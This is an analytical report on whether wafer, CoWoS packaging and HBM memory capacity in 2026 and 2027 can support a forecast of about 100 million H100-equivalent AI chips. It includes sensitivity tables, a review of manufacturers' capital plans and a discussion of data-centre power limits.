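An accelerator needs wafers, packaging and memory, so the scarcest of the three limits how many the industry can make. Each looks sufficient for the forecast when considered on its own. In the table below, capacity means the supply that AI chips could use in time for sale that year, and the last column divides the central estimate of capacity by the central estimate of the requirement.

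| | Requirement (low / central / high) | Capacity (low / central / high) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: leading-edge wafers | 310,000 / 470,000 / 1.0M | 0.9M / 1.1M / 1.3M | 2.3 |
| 2026: CoWoS wafers | 460,000 / 690,000 / 860,000 | 830,000 / 900,000 / 940,000 | 1.30 |
| 2026: HBM, gigabytes | 2.3B / 2.5B / 2.8B | 2.3B / 2.6B / 3.0B | 1.04 |
| 2027: leading-edge wafers | 480,000 / 730,000 / 1.6M | 1.3M / 1.9M / 2.3M | 2.6 |
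| 2027: CoWoS wafers | 730,000 / 1.08M / 1.28M | 1.08M / 1.34M / 1.53M | 1.24 |
| 2027: HBM, gigabytes | 2.9B / 3.3B / 4.0B | 2.8B / 3.5B / 4.3B | 1.06 |

The wafer capacity figure covers only AI's share of N3 output and excludes the N5 lines that make Blackwell chips. The high estimates of wafer requirements include server processors and networking chips. The three estimates of packaging capacity for 2026 are based on TSMC ending the year at 110,000, 130,000 or 140,000 wafers per month.

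The central memory figure involves the most judgement. It is based on the assumptions that HBM cost $16.50 a gigabyte in 2025 and that output grows by a third a year from then, about halfway between the 25% expected for all DRAM and the 42% in Micron's market projection. That growth rate doesn't look too high. Epoch AI estimates HBM sales of $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and holding sales at that level in each quarter of 2026 would mean 28% growth at constant prices. According to 董, SK Hynix expects its DRAM shipments to rise by about 25% in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone, partly because of the new HBM4 lines at M15X.

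The central case also fits the roughly 30 million H100e the industry will probably sell in 2026, if Nvidia uses up the memory it held in January.

### The stock that memory would allow

Memory has the lowest ratio in both years. In 2027 there would be enough memory for TSMC's customers to sell 61 million H100e, 1.06 times the 57.6 million that the forecast needs from them. Chinese factories would add 2.4 million, bringing the total to 63 million. The stock would reach about 103 million at the end of 2027 if it started from Dean's 40 million a year earlier. It would reach 111 million if it started from the 50 million that sales data suggest and the 2 million made in 2023 were retired.

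Li and Bye (2026) also treat HBM supply as the limit in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They use projected HBM shipments through 2027 to work out how many GPUs the industry could build.

The wafer ratio of 2.6 may be too high, because AI's share of N3 capacity also has to supply the other chips in each server. With the larger requirement of 1.6 million wafers, the ratio falls to 1.19, slightly below the ratio for packaging. The limits set by wafers, packaging and memory may therefore be fairly close together, and extra memory alone would not raise output by much more than a tenth.

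### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The calculations start from Dean's 40 million unless otherwise stated. The central result is 103 million.

| Input | Values tried | Stock at the end of 2027 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, for a hypothetical chip | 16-bit / 8-bit | 90M / 138M |
| Memory per H100-sized die | 167 / 120 gigabytes | 93M / 112M |
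| Which chips count | only those running, if installation takes a quarter | 82M–86M |
| Growth of HBM output | 25% / 42% a year | 97M / 111M |
| Price of HBM in 2025 | $18 / $15 a gigabyte | 98M / 109M |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | 50M instead of 40M | 111M |
| Performance density | 2.2 instead of 2.4 | 98M |
| CoWoS expansion in 2027 | none / to 250,000 wpm | 100M / 103M |
| Time lag for memory | 16 weeks instead of 8 | 101M |
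| CoWoS used by other products | Nvidia's Vera processor as well as Venice | 103M |
| Packages per CoWoS wafer | low / high count | 103M |
| Logic die yield | 47% / 85% | 103M |

The choice of number format changes the result most, even though it doesn't depend on manufacturing capacity. The central estimate of memory supply is enough for about 11.9 million Rubin-sized packages. If each ran at 4 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit and 16 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit, they would count as 48 million H100e in 16-bit or 95 million in 8-bit. Checking the forecast at the end of 2027 would therefore require choosing a format first.

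The next assumption is memory per die, for which the table uses a fairly narrow range. In a more extreme case, where every accelerator had the 768 gigabytes of the memory-heavy Rubin in Dean's inference analysis, the stock would reach only about 68 million.

Die yield, packages per wafer and competing uses of CoWoS have almost no effect on the result, because each concerns a component less scarce than memory. They would matter if memory were plentiful. If HBM grew at Dean's 65% a year, packaging would limit the stock to 114 million, or to 103 million if Vera needs CoWoS.

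Suppose that HBM grows by only 25% a year, that it cost $18 a gigabyte in 2025, and that performance density stays on its trend of 2.2. Memory would limit output to 52 million H100e, and the lower density would reduce that to 48 million. The stock would end 2027 at 88 million, or 96 million if it began the year at 50 million. Both totals fall slightly short of the forecast.

Suppose instead that HBM grows by 42% a year, the 2025 price is $16.50, density is 2.4, and the stock begins the year at 50 million. Output would be 71 million, and the stock would end the year at 119 million. TSMC could package that many chips at 200,000 wafers a month, and it would have just enough wafers even with the larger allowance for supporting chips.

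The second combination looks somewhat more likely because the sales data already support its starting stock, while the first requires HBM growth slower than memory makers had reached by late 2025.

### Do the plans confirm the forecast or repeat it?

Dean based the growth rates partly on capacity plans from 2024. If the plans for 2027 only extend those earlier plans, we would expect them to fit the forecast, so the fit is poor evidence that the forecast is right. The comparison is more informative where manufacturers changed their plans after April 2025 for their own reasons.

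| Plan or projection | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS capacity, end of 2026 | 90,000 wpm (December 2024) | 130,000 wpm (mid-2026) | +44% |
| CoWoS capacity, end of 2027 | 155,000 wpm (KGI's earlier forecast) | 200,000 wpm (July 2026) | +29% |
| TSMC's capital spending, 2026 | $52B–$56B (January 2026) | $60B–$64B (July 2026) | +15% |
| Micron's capital spending, fiscal 2026 | $20B (December 2025) | about $27B (actual) | +35% |
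| DRAM shipments, 2026 | 20% growth (December 2025) | 25% growth (September 2026) | +4% |

Packaging supports the forecast. If TSMC had kept to the plan that TrendForce relayed in December 2024 and then continued expanding at the same average rate, it would have reached about 140,000 wafers per month at the end of 2027. After supplying other products, including AMD's Venice, it would have had about 860,000 CoWoS wafers left for accelerators. That is 20% less than the forecast requires and would have limited the stock to 88 million. Without Venice there would have been just enough wafers, so part of the increase in planned capacity since December 2024 only makes room for a product that nobody had to allow for at the time.

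The spending increases matter less, because most of the money buys capacity for 2028 and later. Still, TSMC announced in July that it would spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, more than the $53.6 billion analysts had expected (S&P Global, 2026).

For memory, the planned volume changes very little. The forecast is within reach because the industry's HBM output in 2025 was already so high. This conclusion rests on actual production rather than plans, and it does not depend on Dean's growth rate, which was too high.

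A second circularity is harder to remove. TSMC plans its capacity around what its customers, and their customers, say they will need. Analysts estimate CoWoS capacity partly from the orders of Nvidia and others. If AI companies expect very fast growth, that expectation affects chip orders, TSMC's plans and the analysts' figures, so agreement among the three does not count as three independent pieces of evidence. Dean was also writing when such expectations were common.

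This objection seriously weakens the plans as evidence that anyone will want 100 million H100e. It matters less for judging whether factories could make that many, because a machine that TSMC installs because of an over-optimistic order still works.

The wafer and HBM estimates for 2025 depend less on the assumptions, because they come from revenue on products that companies had already sold. Goldman Sachs puts that year's HBM market at $36 billion, close to Micron's $35 billion. If Epoch AI had overestimated chip sales by a tenth, its figures for both components and dies would be about a tenth too high, but the ratio of components to dies, which determines the requirement for 2027, would barely change.

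TSMC's accounts also provide a rough check on the CoWoS wafer estimate. Epoch AI puts the price of a wafer at $12,000 for the older type and $17,000 for the newer one, and the four designers paid about $14,800 on average. At that price, the full 645,000 wafers of 2025 would have been worth $9.5 billion. TSMC's revenue from all advanced packaging was about $12.5 billion, which leaves $3 billion for its other packaging processes. The wafer estimate is therefore consistent with the revenue, although a somewhat lower one would be too.

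There is no independent check on the figure of 200,000 wafers per month at the end of 2027. The best independent evidence for it would be deliveries of packaging equipment in the first half of that year.

### Whether manufacturers will carry out their plans

Planned production lines still have to be built, and packaging plans have a mixed record. Bajarin (2026), in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, reviews old industry forecasts for the consultancy Creative Strategies. One from August 2023 put CoWoS capacity in 2025 at 25,000 to 30,000 wafers per month, and a model from January 2025 put it above 80,000 by the fourth quarter. Epoch AI later collected estimates of 65,000 to 75,000, so the first forecast was far too low and the second was at least 7% too high. A projection of 70,000 from December 2024 was in the middle of that range.

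The fall in chip shares in autumn 2026 is a reason to expect cuts. Investors worried about the return on AI spending, how companies would finance it, and calls to slow AI development. TSMC held its earnings call on 15 October, during a sell-off. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand and expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. It kept its spending plan for the year. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors, but it also said it tests its customers' forecasts by examining their finances, construction and power supply. It had sent a team to the United States to look at data centres and electricity.

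On 10 November TSMC's board approved another $40.9 billion, bringing the year's approvals to about $146.6 billion, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026). About 48% of the November sum is for advanced-process equipment. The budget also covers advanced packaging, and 金融界's *台积电董事会批准约409.27亿美元资本预算 用于长期产能扩张* (2026) describes the budget as a regular board approval. The year's approvals are more than twice TSMC's planned 2026 spending, which means much of the money is for later years, and TSMC could still slow down. But the board could have been more cautious in November, and it still approved a large budget.

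SK Hynix kept building through an earlier fall like this, when its shares halved between June and August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *SK Hynix $720bn bet meets a halved share price*). In October it said it would adjust investment and production if demand fell short, a decision it bases partly on whether customers can pay and whether the rest of their supply chain is ready (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "수요 예상 못 미치면 투자·생산계획 탄력 조정"*). In a filing on 25 November, SK Hynix confirmed that it would return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for the year but did not mention a change in capital spending (박, 2026, *반도체주 급락 속…SK하이닉스, '100조 주주환원' 재확인*).

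That payout is about twice what SK Hynix plans to invest in 2026. *SK Hynix keeps US and Japan expansion options open* (Hsiao, 2026) puts the planned investment in the high 40 trillions of won. The company therefore has the money to expand, and if it cut back, it would be because it doubted demand.

Micron's and Samsung's plans are less certain because both companies last gave guidance before shares fell in November, Micron in September and Samsung with its third-quarter results.

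Cuts would probably come too late to matter. The forecast counts packaging and memory production only until early November 2027, and packaging machines ordered after March would arrive too late to help. Much of the capacity will also exist by the end of 2026. If TSMC and the memory makers stopped expanding then, TSMC's CoWoS lines at 130,000 wpm would still meet the requirement exactly. HBM production at its year-end rate would provide about 95% of the memory, enough for a stock of 97 million.

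The larger risk is that customers cancel orders and manufacturers leave existing lines idle. Long-term agreements partly protect against this. SK Hynix's usually run for five years and include deposits and agreed price ranges, and Micron's oblige customers to pay for memory even if they don't take it. Demand is also well above what the forecast requires. Customers want about 2.7 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, including 270,000 for Venice, and the forecast's accelerators need 1.08 million. Orders for everything except Venice could fall by more than half and still meet that need.

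However, buyers may be unable to pay for the chips they have contracted to buy. Many of the chips will go to cloud companies that plan to rent them to a few AI developers, and those developers depend on outside finance. If several developers lost that finance at once, cloud companies could ask to delay deliveries, and suppliers might agree to keep their largest customers. That could reduce output in 2027 even if capacity plans didn't change. The delays would probably have to begin in the first half of the year to reduce the December stock by much.

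### Power, buildings and useful work

The comparison of factories does not show whether there will be enough data centre capacity to run the finished chips. Dean expects the world's AI data centres to need 62 GW at the end of 2027, up from 29 GW a year earlier. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the existing stock of chips at over 10 GW in January 2026.

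Dean's forecast of a 33 GW increase in power in one year may be too low. That is enough for 60 million H100e at 550 watts each, but at the efficiency of Nvidia's GB200, the computing equipment alone would need about 50 GW. On SK Hynix's October call, management cited forecasts that cloud companies' approved power capacity would more than double in 2027 and that their capital spending would grow by over 60%, close to Dean's growth rates of 2.1x and 67%. But approved capacity may not be connected yet, and chips can't run until it is.

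Buildings are a separate problem. Bajarin notes that a July 2024 forecast expected data-centre racks to average 40 kilowatts by 2030, while Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks already draw 120 to 142 kilowatts. An average rack will draw less than Nvidia's most powerful ones, but a hall designed for 40-kilowatt racks would need changes before it could take the Nvidia racks. Bajarin counts computing capacity only once the whole rack is in service.

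In the central case, if installation took two quarters instead of one, about 65 to 69 million of the 103 million H100e companies had bought would be running at the end of 2027.

H100e also measures only peak processing speed, but running a large model depends on memory and the links between chips too. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that includes them. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its 8-bit processing capacity grew 2.6x.

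By that measure, each H100e in the stock could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. A stock somewhat below 100 million might then run at least as many AI agents as Dean expected, but it could run fewer if designers responded to the memory shortage by putting less HBM beside each processor. Dean allows for this in the part of the supplement that matters most to the story, by using memory bandwidth instead of H100e to estimate how many AI researchers the leading developer could run.
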